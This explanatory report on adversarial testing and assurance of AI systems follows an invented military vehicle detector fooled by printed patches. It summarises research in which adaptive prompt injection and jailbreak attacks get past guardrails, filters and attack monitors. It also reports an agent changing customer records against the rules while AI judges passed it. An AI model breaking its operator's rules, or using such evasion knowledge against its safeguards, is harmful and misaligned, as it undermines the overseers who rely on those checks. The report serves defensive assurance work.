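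The true robust accuracy is probably lower than 31%. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines it as the share of test pictures for which no successful change exists within the budget. Finding one successful change proves that a picture is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is safe, because a better search might have succeeded. The measured figure includes every picture for which the search failed, so 31% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those 1,000 vehicles and that budget.

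Certified defences provide a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer for a particular input. The share of inputs with such a guarantee is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The guarantees that Jung and Szyller examined cover small changes spread across a picture, so they would not help against a printed patch.

An average can also hide the cases that are easiest to attack. To expose them, Jung and Szyller deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training pictures, choosing ones close to the boundary between two categories. They trained a model with a well-known defence, then searched for small changes to those pictures that would make the model give the right answer. The search succeeded on 91% of the mislabelled pictures that the model had learned to get wrong, while a standard attack on the same model succeeded on 37% of ordinary pictures.

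Jung and Szyller chose the planted pictures for their fragility, so the 91% is not an estimate of how often a real attack would work. The method requires retraining the model, which an operator who rents one cannot do. But any operator can ask for results by type of vehicle, background and camera angle. The invented detector might never find one type of lorry, and the overall figure of 31% would not show this.

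### Finding the operating limit

The tester now has enough to say where the unit can use the detector. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Condition | Vehicles tested | Vehicles found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |
| Fog, visibility 2 km | 500 | 455 | 91% |
| Fog, visibility 1 km | 500 | 430 | 86% |
| Fog, visibility 500 m | 500 | 305 | 61% |
| Clear daylight, patch on every roof | 1,000 | 310 | 31% |

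The unit required 85%. The detector seems to pass at 1 km visibility, but with 500 vehicles the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the real figure could be 83%. At 2 km the margin is about 2.5 points, and even the bottom of the range is above 85%. The weather limit is therefore daylight with at least 2 km visibility, and it excludes night because nobody tested the detector then.

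Restricting the detector to certain weather does not protect against the patch, so the unit has to limit what it concludes from the pictures. If an enemy has had the chance to prepare its lorries, the unit cannot assume that the road is clear when the detector reports nothing. It needs another source, such as radar, before it tells troops to move. The tester tried only to hide vehicles, so the unit still does not know how easily an enemy could make the detector report vehicles that are not there.

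Advai has published one such method, *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, in the government's collection of assurance techniques. It starts by testing the system against problems a person could guess, such as a foggy or rotated picture, and against small, unexpected changes that an attacker might exploit. Advai uses the failures to set "operational limits", the points beyond which the system is likely to fail. Managers use these limits to decide where to deploy the system.

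The logic is sound, but the case study gives no failure rates and does not explain how Advai gets from a set of failures to a limit. It does admit to four limitations:

- The testing is not exhaustive and may miss some situations.
- It needs expert knowledge and continual re-evaluation as technology and threats change.
- The customer needs its own experts to relate the failures to the risks it is willing to take.
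- Limits that are too strict may stop the system from learning and adapting.

The need for in-house expertise is probably the hardest of these for most operators to meet. The 85% in the invented case came from the unit, because a tester who does not know what the troops will do with a warning has no basis for choosing it. The concern about learning applies mainly to systems that keep training in service, and much less to a detector that stays the same between updates. Advai also acknowledges in its object-detection case study that making a model more resilient may reduce its ordinary accuracy.

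### Why a clean run of random trials proves little

Suppose a system handles 300 randomly chosen test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.99%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the system fails on no more than about 1% of such cases. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of trials, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

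This calculation assumes that future cases will come at random from the same source as the test cases, but an attacker chooses cases deliberately. If one picture in 100,000 contains an arrangement of shapes that makes the detector fail, there is a 99.7% chance that 300 random trials will miss it, and in everyday use the weakness hardly matters. But an enemy who searches for that arrangement and finds it can paint it on every lorry. The detector's failure rate on those lorries could then be close to 100%, even though the tester's 1% figure was correct for random cases.

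Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 3% per attempt it is about 95%, and at 5% it is over 99%. So when a supplier reports that an attack "works only 1% of the time", the system may still be one that an attacker could probably get past in an afternoon.

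*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, points out that real attempts are rarely independent. A near copy of a failed attack will probably fail too, while an attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed. The survey recommends that testers choose the number of attempts in advance, then report success per attempt and in total, along with their rule for stopping.

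### Testing language models and agents

When the target is a language model, the tester changes words instead of pixels. A sentence has no obvious equivalent of ε, since adding the word "not" can reverse its meaning. More often, the test limits the number of attempts and the places where the attacker can put text, such as an email or a web page. To test an agent, the tester also has to build imitation mailboxes, databases and other tools, so that the agent can do something wrong without harming anyone.

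*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, shows that attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can revise them and try again. Its testers attacked seven agents on 1,024 tasks. A fixed set of malicious instructions succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise the instructions after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%.

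Success rates over repeated attempts differed from those given by the formula for independent attempts. Against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the first attempt succeeded on about 2% of tasks. The formula gives 73% over 64 attempts, but the actual figure was 31%. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, looked safer on the first attempt, when attackers succeeded on only 0.6% of tasks. The formula gives 32% over 64 attempts, but the attackers reached 95%.

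Attacks also succeeded more often when they only had to distort Sonnet 5's answer (41% of tasks) than when they had to make it change something in an application (8%). An operator whose agent can issue work orders would want to see these figures separately. NIST argues that AI security tests have to keep adapting, because real attackers tailor their methods to each target. It recommends competitions in which people try to break real models and their defences.

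A new British pilot takes another approach, testing agents among simulated people. The government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund is backing a trial of VerifyAX, a platform from the British company Conscium, according to Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2 December 2026). The trial will explore how departments could assess agents for particular jobs, such as helping an intelligence analyst prepare a briefing.

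VerifyAX surrounds the agent with computer-controlled characters, an idea from video games. One character may be a helpful colleague and another may try to mislead the agent. Some tests ask for a detail that the source material does not establish, to see whether the agent admits the gap or invents an answer. A separate AI model then scores the conversation, and human reviewers can read it to see which answer caused a poor score. Departments can repeat a test after changes to the agent's model or instructions, to check whether an agent that used to admit uncertainty has started to guess.

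Characters suit the testing of agents better than a fixed list of questions because they can respond to what the agent says and press it further. It is not known how closely they resemble real colleagues or enemies. Conscium says VerifyAX can certify an agent for a particular role, but the pilot has not yet shown how useful its assessments are.

### How reliable are AI judges?

A platform such as VerifyAX can produce more conversations than people have time to read, so it needs an automatic judge. AI judges can be good at assessing ordinary work. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of how agents follow written procedures, an AI judge agreed with human judgments on about 96% of 941 decisions. In *PAUSE* (2026), which covers personal assistants, agreement was 77% to 87%, depending on the judge and the task's difficulty.

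Judges have done worse at noticing forbidden actions, and their consistency is a poor guide to whether they are right. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the customer records, in only 56.2% of cases.

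Human annotators confirmed that in 11 of the conversations the agent had changed a record against the rules, for example by cancelling a booking it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11. Such conversations can end politely, with a satisfied customer. A judge built on a stronger model still passed six. When Im also gave that judge the company's policy, it failed all 11, but also most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

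A simple rule that used no AI caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change to the records with whether a change was made. The sample is small, and the rule had an advantage because the benchmark states in advance which tasks call for a change. That information isn't available in a live service, but a tester who writes the scenarios has it, so there is little reason to leave this part of the scoring to an AI judge.

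Attacks make outputs even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI safety judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of language models, most of them under attack. The judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They often marked harmless answers as harmful, which made attacks look more successful than they were. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes all gave the same wrong answer.

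These results probably make AI judges look worse than they are in general. The human labellers saw only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many easy cases where a model plainly refused. The four judges were also older, specialised models. Even so, the two studies found opposite errors, as Im's judge missed real failures and the safety judges reported false ones. An operator therefore cannot correct an AI judge's score by assuming it is always too generous or too harsh. People need to check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

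### Reporting and retesting

A useful report lets another tester repeat the work. It records the exact version of the model, its settings, the attacker's access and budget, and the number of attempts, including those that failed. It also explains what each failure means for the operator. A commander can do more with "The detector misses lorries with adversarial patches in clear weather, so a lack of detections is not a reason to move troops" than with a robust accuracy of 31%. The full report contains working attacks, so the operator must guard it as carefully as the system itself.

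The results apply only to the system as it was when it was tested. Advai says a customer needs a reassessment whenever somebody updates the model or introduces new data. A new camera, a different confidence threshold or an extra permission for an agent can matter just as much. If the operator rents a model over the internet, the supplier may change it without much notice, so the contract should require a warning.

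In a retest, replaying the old attacks takes little effort and shows whether a repair stopped them, but not whether it stops new ones. Suppose the developer of the invented detector retrains it on pictures of patched vehicles, and it now finds 88% of vehicles carrying the original patches. The tester then designs a fresh patch against the retrained model, and the detector finds only 52% of vehicles carrying it. The new robust accuracy is therefore at most 52%, which is an improvement on 31% but still far below the 85% the unit requires. The tester also has to repeat the clear-weather and fog tests, because the retraining may have made the detector worse at finding ordinary vehicles.

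## What protection do providers supply after the test?

In the invented example, the army unit needs a detector that finds at least 85% of vehicles, but even after retraining it finds only 52% of those with a patch on the roof. The unit can try to improve the detector, screen its inputs, monitor it for signs of trouble, or arrange its own work so that a missed vehicle does less harm. Suppliers offer help with all four.

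### Restricting use to tested conditions

The simplest measure is a rule about when to switch the system off. The unit's rule allows the detector to be used only in daylight with at least 2 km of visibility. This avoids the errors that bad weather causes and requires no work on the model, but the unit loses the detector outside those conditions. If the road is foggy on 60 days a year, the unit needs another way to watch it on those days.

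Software can enforce the rule by checking a visibility sensor and withholding reports when conditions are outside the limits, which is safer than relying on tired staff to remember an instruction. The rule fails when an unmeasured condition changes, such as the type of lorry on the road, and it doesn't protect against an adversarial patch in clear daylight.

### Retraining on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the computer searches for a harmful change to each training picture, as a tester would, and adjusts the model until it gets the altered picture right. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report some of the best recent results against printed attacks. Their method adds small patches to objects in the training pictures, concentrated where the model is most sensitive, and faint noise across the whole picture. They then attacked the retrained detector with full knowledge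 of it. The table gives the detector's average precision at finding people.

| Attack | No defence | Trained on square patches only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | Not given | 95.4% |
| Patch | 37.3% | 35.4% | 77.6% |
| Clothes with a repeating pattern | 0.2% | 1.6% | 60.2% |
| Clothes with a camouflage-like pattern | 0.3% | 0.8% | 56.4% |

The full method reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point and needed about as much computing as normal training. Training on square patches alone gave no protection even against patches, so a buyer learns little from a supplier's statement that it has "retrained the model on attacked examples" without knowing which examples it used.

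The gains also depended on the model. With a second type of detector, the score against patches rose only from 53.9% to 58.0%. Nearly all the tests were digital, and they involved people seen from the ground rather than vehicles seen from the air. An operator who rents a model usually cannot retrain it this way.

### Filters for pictures and text

A filter checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks like an attack. The filter doesn't change the model, so an operator can add one to a model it rents.

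Picture filters look for a patch and blank it out or smooth it over. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine filters on 94,000 attacked pictures. Without a filter, the detectors' average score for finding people was 31%. The best filter, NutNet, raised it to 77% and took 71 milliseconds per picture. Another, PAD, reached 76% but took about 30 seconds, which is far too slow for live drone video. In photographs of real printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches, which caused detection errors.

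Text filters, often sold as guardrails, are usually small language models trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. An input filter checks each prompt, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) tested six detectors of hostile prompts, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, and found that small changes to the text could evade such guardrails completely while the hostile instruction still worked. The researchers finished disclosing the techniques in April 2025, so suppliers may since have fixed some of the weaknesses.

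### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of older attacks, but a real attacker who is blocked by a filter will change the attack and try again. Researchers learned from work on images that they have to test a defence against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that the same is true for language models.

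Two studies show how large the difference can be. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed patterned shirts and trousers and filmed two actors wearing them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

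| Defence | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector retrained on faint noise (Zhang and colleagues) | 5% | 77% |
| Prompts that stress the user's real task (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Language model trained to resist injected instructions (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |

Zhang and colleagues also designed one outfit to evade three versions of a detector at once. The outfit hid the wearer in at least 65% of frames against each of the nine defences they tried. Five were filters that mask or smooth suspicious areas of the picture. Three of these filters reduced the outfit's success rate from 96% to between 70% and 88%, but the other two, SAC and NAPGuard, made no difference. NAPGuard, which had averaged 76% in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, probably failed because it had learned to recognise patches and a whole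 outfit does not look like one. The test used only two actors, and the retrained detector was older than the one in *PBCAT*, which is by some of the same researchers.

Four of the 12 language model defences were filters. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. One defence that relied on a hidden check let through 76% of attacks designed without knowledge of it, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. In a subset of cases, contestants in a public competition collectively beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of those cases.

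These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An operator can hide that score and limit the number of attempts. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) suggests that developers limit query rates when they give outside customers access to a model. Some newer models also resist attacks for longer, as *BrowseSafe++* found with Sonnet 5. Few tests of web-browsing agents yet set more realistic limits on attackers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tries to do so by allowing the attacker up to ten rounds of feedback.

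Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, because they stop unsophisticated attackers and are easy to install. An operator who buys a filter should ask for its score against an attack adapted to it, and should expect a determined opponent to get past it eventually.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence offers a way out of this contest, because its guarantee holds against every attack of a stated kind, including ones that nobody has invented. The best-known method is randomised smoothing. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If 90% of the copies come back as "lorry", a small deliberate change to the original cannot swing enough of them to alter the result. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*,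 give the guarantee, which in its simpler form is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer, and σ (sigma) is the strength of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a distance along the bell curve. A change to the input smaller than R cannot alter the answer. If p is 90% and σ is 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The computer measures the size of a change by squaring the change in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, adding the squares and taking the square root. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, so the size of that change is √3, or about 1.73. An R of 0.64 therefore covers faint changes spread across the picture, but not one pixel turned from black to white, let alone a printed patch.

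The guarantee also requires a lot of computation, because a tight estimate of p takes between 10,000 and 100,000 runs of the model for each picture. At 10 milliseconds each, 10,000 runs done one after another take 100 seconds. Developers usually also have to train the model on noisy pictures, which can make it less accurate on clear ones. Lin and colleagues replace most of the runs with an approximation of how noise passes through the model, and report speeds up to 494 times faster on small devices. A buyer would need to know how close the approximation is for its own model.

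*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the repeated runs by building a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best model was right on 57.0% of unaltered pictures and provably right on 41.2% for changes up to about 0.14. For a version designed for changes up to 1, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. Ordinary models get more than 80% of unaltered ImageNet pictures right, so an operator who wanted this guarantee would have to accept many more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

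These figures may understate a certified model's robustness in practice. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness exceeded the certified figure by up to 30 percentage points. However, the measurements used a fixed attack, and errors were counted differently for the two figures.

Other certificates cover patches, but only within narrow limits. *CertMask* (2025) tests its guarantee on ImageNet with square patches covering 1% to 3% of the picture. Zheng and colleagues tried two certified defences for object detectors, which scored 68% to 71%, while the best uncertified filters stayed above 80%. The computation needed for one of the certified defences grows exponentially with the number of patches, and a convoy of ten lorries could carry ten patches.

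A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. If a patch has already made the model classify a lorry as a tree, the model may certify "tree". Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a certificate therefore cannot show whether an input is clean or already under attack. They add that certificates can help an attacker work out where to search, so operators should show them only to people they trust.

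### Live monitoring and the cost of false alarms

Monitoring for drift compares recent inputs and outputs with those from the test, for example the brightness of the pictures, the number of vehicles reported each hour or the spread of confidence scores. It works best when the operator later learns the right answer. An electricity company learns the true demand soon after each forecast and can calculate the error, but an army unit may never find out which lorries its detector missed. An attacker can also change the data slowly enough that each day looks normal.

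Attack monitors usually score each input for how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), these detectors can miss almost all attacks adapted to evade them, and they raise false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce a lot of work. Suppose an operator screens 100,000 inputs a day, 20 of which are attacks, and staff need three minutes to check each alarm. All the figures in this table are invented.

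| Alarm threshold | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms a day | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1% | 12 of 20 | 100 | 6 hours |
| Medium | 1% | 18 of 20 | 1,000 | 51 hours |
| Low | 5% | 19 of 20 | 5,000 | 251 hours |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the operator needs about seven people working full shifts to check the alarms, and only one alarm in 57 is real. Staff who see that many false alarms are likely to start dismissing alarms without checking them. The operator could avoid this work by automatically blocking every suspicious input, but it would then refuse about 1,000 legitimate payments or messages a day.

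The choice of threshold depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches six more attacks but adds about 45 hours of work, or seven and a half hours per extra attack caught. A bank would probably accept that to stop a £50,000 fraud but not a £50 one. Moving to the low threshold catches one more attack but adds another 200 hours, which makes sense only if that attack could be disastrous. A supplier can measure the rates at each threshold, but the operator has to choose which threshold to use. If attackers adapt, the number caught will fall while the false alarms continue.

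### What UK providers say they supply

Advai, the British testing firm, also offers guardrails and monitoring. The whole platform costs £30,000 per licence per month, according to its listing on the government's Digital Marketplace. The guardrails handle only queries to language models, so they would not help the army unit. The listing describes monitoring of "performance, bugs and resource", and the metrics it names are processor use, memory, disk and web requests, which would reveal an overloaded server but not a printed patch.

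DASA describes more ambitious products in its case study of Advai, including live monitoring for weaknesses in AI and a system that automatically retrains models in the field. Field retraining could help a unit that meets a new kind of adversarial patch and cannot wait months for an update. But the enemy can influence what the camera sees in the field, and could use this to poison the training data. Each retrained model also needs testing. A buyer should ask who labels the pictures, which tests a new version has to pass before use, and how quickly the unit can go back to the old one.

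Neither the listing nor the case study gives performance figures for these products, and no independent measurement of any British provider's guardrails, live monitoring or field retraining appears to be public. The published tests of filters cover free software and products from companies such as Google and Microsoft, which performed poorly against adapted attacks. Advai's guardrails might do better, but a buyer has no evidence that they would. Advai also has a commercial interest in both finding problems and selling the remedy.

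### Limiting what an agent may do

Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the harm when an attack gets past the other defences. The code of practice tells operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each. The electricity company's maintenance agent, for example, could draft work orders for a person to issue, or it could issue up to ten small orders a day itself but not cancel an urgent repair. Ordinary software outside the model would enforce these limits, so a hidden instruction that manipulates the model could not remove them.

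The company gives up some of the time and labour that the agent was supposed to save. An attacker can still misuse the remaining permissions, and two permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read confidential files and send emails can leak the files.

Limits on actions do not protect the agent's answers either. When *BrowseSafe++* tested Sonnet 5, the agent's answers were easier to attack than its actions. A read-only agent's answers would be just as exposed. The code gives no figures for how much harm such limits prevent, so an operator would have to measure that in its own tests.

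### Falling back to a person or a simpler system

A fallback is whatever the operator uses when the AI is off, wrong or under suspicion. A power company could replace its AI forecast with last week's demand adjusted for temperature, and a bank could return to fixed rules for detecting suspicious payments. The code of practice requires operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan for their AI systems, and recommends being able to restore a "known good state". The code also requires technical measures to make human oversight work where it is one of the safeguards.

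The main difficulty with reverting to manual work is the need for spare staff. If an analyst can watch four video feeds unaided and 20 with a detector's help, the unit needs five times as many analysts whenever it switches the detector off. Staff who rarely do the job by hand also get slower at it.

A fallback does not help if nobody notices the AI has gone wrong, or if the fallback depends on the same corrupted sensors. An attacker may even want to trigger it, for instance by causing so many false alarms that the unit turns off its detector. An operator can find some of these problems by switching the AI off without warning on a quiet day and timing how long staff take to recover.

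### Reducing the chance of failure and limiting the damage

Retraining, certificates and filters reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, while fallbacks and limits on permissions mostly reduce the damage when one does. Suppose a water company uses AI to set the dose of a treatment chemical, and estimates a 2% chance each year of a successful attack that would cost £20 million. Its expected loss is £400,000 a year.

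A filter that stops nine attacks in ten would reduce that to £40,000. A mechanical limit on the dosing pump that keeps the worst case to £1 million would instead reduce it to £20,000. If the attacker then learns to evade the filter, a company with only the filter is back to £400,000. The pump's limit would still work equally well because it does not depend on the model's output.

Operators of physical plant have good reasons to rely heavily on such limits. Poisoned water or a wrecked turbine can do irreversible harm, and serious attacks on AI are too rare to estimate their likelihood with much confidence. The 2% in the example is little more than a guess, whereas an engineer can test whether a relief valve works. Plant operators also had valves, trips and manual controls long before they had AI. The code of practice warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after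 operators apply controls.

Physical limits do not stop every attack. An attacker could spend months keeping the chemical dose slightly too low but within the permitted range. Shutting down is not always safe either, because an electricity company that disconnects customers to protect its equipment causes some of the harm it wanted to avoid.

The army unit has no equivalent of a relief valve to limit the damage from a missed lorry, so it depends on its second source, such as radar, to do this.

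## How does assurance differ from security engineering?

Retraining a detector, filtering its images and adding radar are security engineering, because they change the system so that it resists attack or fails less badly. Assurance gives the person deciding whether to use the changed system reasons for confidence or doubt, with evidence they can check. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk.

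| | Security engineering | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can we make this system harder to defeat? | How far can we trust this system for this use, and how do we know? |
| Product | A changed system | A judgement and its evidence, which may be unfavourable |
| Timing | From the first design until retirement | Before each decision to buy, use, change or keep the system |
| Independence | Engineers work best when they are close to the system | Assurers are more credible when they gain nothing from a favourable answer |
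| Who acts on the result | Developers and maintainers | The person who accepts the risk, such as a commander |

A supplier can be good at security engineering but poor at assurance, or the reverse. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross domain product assurance* describes a client, Acubed IT, whose product moves data between systems at different security classifications. The controls were in place, but much of the detail stayed with the technical team, and buyers could not easily see how the product dealt with the risks they cared about. NCC Group is advertising assurance work it sold, but the problem it describes is believable. Assurance can also be excellent when the system is poor, for example if a report shows that a detector misses half of all disguised vehicles.

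Independence matters more in assurance because suppliers have a reason to stop work early and describe the results favourably. The supplier pays for another month of retraining, while troops bear the consequences if the model misses a lorry. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson observes that systems often fail when one party pays for protection and another bears the risk of failure.

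### What the engineer and the assurer do with the patch

In the invented example, the tester found that a printed patch on the roof hides vehicles from the army unit's detector. The engineer has to address this and will probably start by retraining the detector. One obstacle is a shortage of labelled images. Drone footage is plentiful, but somebody has to draw a box around every vehicle by hand before a detector can learn from it.

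Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, worked with fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures from each site. Their detectors included YOLOv3, the model that Woo and Lee attacked. The training had three stages:

1. They trained the detector on ordinary pictures from the site.
2. They blacked out everything outside the boxes and pasted patches of random pixels onto the cars, so that the detector had to learn from the cars themselves and cope with clutter on them.
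3. They mixed the original pictures back in, because the detector might otherwise have learned that anything not black is a car.

They then attacked the result with patches designed without knowledge of the defence and others designed to beat it. The detector's confidence on unaltered pictures stayed above 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best existing defences, and trials with printed patches also showed an improvement.

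An engineer has good reason to try this method because it needs no extra labelling, but an assurer cannot simply add the result to the unit's file. Wang and colleagues mainly used a fixed camera above a street, and they looked for cars, not lorries. The 0.32 gain in confidence was also the largest they found, and a gain helps the unit only if it lifts a vehicle above the reporting threshold.

The assurer's job is to work out how the patch affects the claim that the detector is fit for the unit's purpose, which requires somebody to have written that claim down.

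### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the case also states the assumptions that have to hold. In one of their examples, a system finds workers with an infrared camera. The assumption is that the camera can detect body heat through clothes, so the operator may have to restrict what people wear.

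The unit's case might look like this, with invented figures from tests of the retrained detector.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight with at least 2 km of visibility, the detector finds at least 85% of vehicles on the road, even if an enemy tries to hide them |
| Argument | The claim holds if the detector finds 85% of ordinary vehicles in those conditions and no enemy can push it below 85% |
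| Evidence | The retrained detector found 93% of 1,000 vehicles in clear daylight and 90% of 500 in fog with 2 km of visibility |
| Assumptions | The test pictures resemble the unit's road, and the camera and confidence threshold are the ones used in service |
| Rebuttal | With a newly designed patch on every roof, the detector found only 52% |

The detector works on ordinary vehicles, but an enemy can push its performance well below 85%, so the claim fails. Specialists call this kind of objection a defeater. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team must investigate each defeater and either refute it with evidence or sustain it and change the system or the argument. The case is incomplete until they have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

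The unit cannot refute the finding that the detector spots only 52% of patched lorries, so the engineer adds a radar and the assurer changes the claim to say that the detector and radar together find at least 85% of vehicles. Suppose the radar misses 10% of lorries. If the two failed independently, both would miss a patched lorry 4.8% of the time (48% of 10%), and the unit would find about 95%. But an enemy may arrange for them to fail together. In the worst case, the detector also misses every lorry that the radar misses, and the unit finds 90%.

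That still passes, but in the worst case the detector contributes nothing and the whole claim depends on the radar. The assurer therefore needs to know how the radar's makers measured the 10%. If nobody was trying to fool the radar during those measurements, the new case has the same gap as the old one.

The risk of false alarms is untested, but the unit might accept this smaller doubt because false alarms take up so little of its analyst's time. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each decision to accept a doubt, the assumptions behind it and how serious the problem could be. If the unit later connects the detector to a weapon, a reviewer can see at once that the reason no longer holds.

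The same paper warns of superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A supplier could, for example, list and refute twenty trivial objections but leave out the patch. The case would look thorough, so a reader should check which objections are missing, as well as whether the supplier answered the others properly.

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) recommends that the supplier and customer write the case together, because the supplier often has information about the system that the customer cannot get elsewhere. The study drew on 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives, and found no clear consensus on who should do which part of the work. Writing the case together gives the supplier some influence over a judgement of its own product. Powell and Oswald also want national security bodies to invest in the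 skills to review the evidence, which would limit that influence.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which tests whether a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which tests whether it meets the user's needs. The MOD's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the ministry's directive on dependable AI, summarises the two in the usual way as "did we build it right" and "did we build the right thing".

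Suppose the unit's contract asked for a detector that finds 85% of vehicles in daylight and did not mention an enemy. The detector passes verification by finding 93%. It fails validation because the unit needs to know whether a road is clear when somebody may be hiding lorries on it. If the contract had specified 85% with a patch of up to a square metre on each roof, the same detector would have failed verification. This matters commercially because a supplier normally has to repair a product that breaks the contract, but may charge extra to meet a need the customer forgot to specify.

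Verifying ordinary software relies on tracing a broad system requirement to software requirements, then to more detailed ones, and finally to particular lines of code and the tests that check them. For example, a water company might require an alarm when the pressure in a pipe exceeds 8 bar. A reviewer can find the line that compares the reading with 8, check it, and trace it back to that requirement. If somebody changes the limit to 9, the reviewer can see which requirement the change affects.

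A model learns to recognise lorries through training, which adjusts millions of numbers together, rather than from a line of code that someone writes. No small group of those numbers corresponds to "lorry" in the way that one line of code corresponds to 8 bar. The MOD acknowledges that with machine learning the trace is often lost at the level of detailed requirements. It asks instead for a demonstration that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the broader requirement. The unit would specify, for example, how many lorries the training pictures must contain, and the heights and light in which they must be seen.

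Data requirements work reasonably well for natural variation, because people can list the kinds of weather and vehicle that the unit expects. They are much less useful against an attacker, who will look for a pattern that nobody listed. Repairs to a model are also harder to check than repairs to ordinary software. A reviewer can read a corrected line of code, but retraining may change any of the model's behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to the fault. Assuring a learned model therefore depends much more on testing, which samples only some of the possible inputs.

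### Penetration tests, safety certificates and compliance audits

Operators already buy several kinds of checks that overlap with adversarial AI assurance, but a system can pass all of them and still be easy to fool. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a case in which penetration testers and a safety board each do their own job properly but miss the weakness. The testers look for familiar software flaws and never examine misleading inputs. The board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but does not realise that an adversarial patch could make the robot move dangerously.

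The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes a penetration test as "a method for gaining assurance" in the security of an IT system, so such a test is one source of evidence for an assurance case. In *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, Ministry of Testing, a professional community for software testers, quotes NCSC guidance that compares the test to a financial audit. A company's own staff track its money every day, and the auditor checks that they do it properly. Similarly, a penetration test should mainly check whether the organisation's own search for weaknesses works. The tester's list of flaws does not establish whether the system is fit for a particular use.

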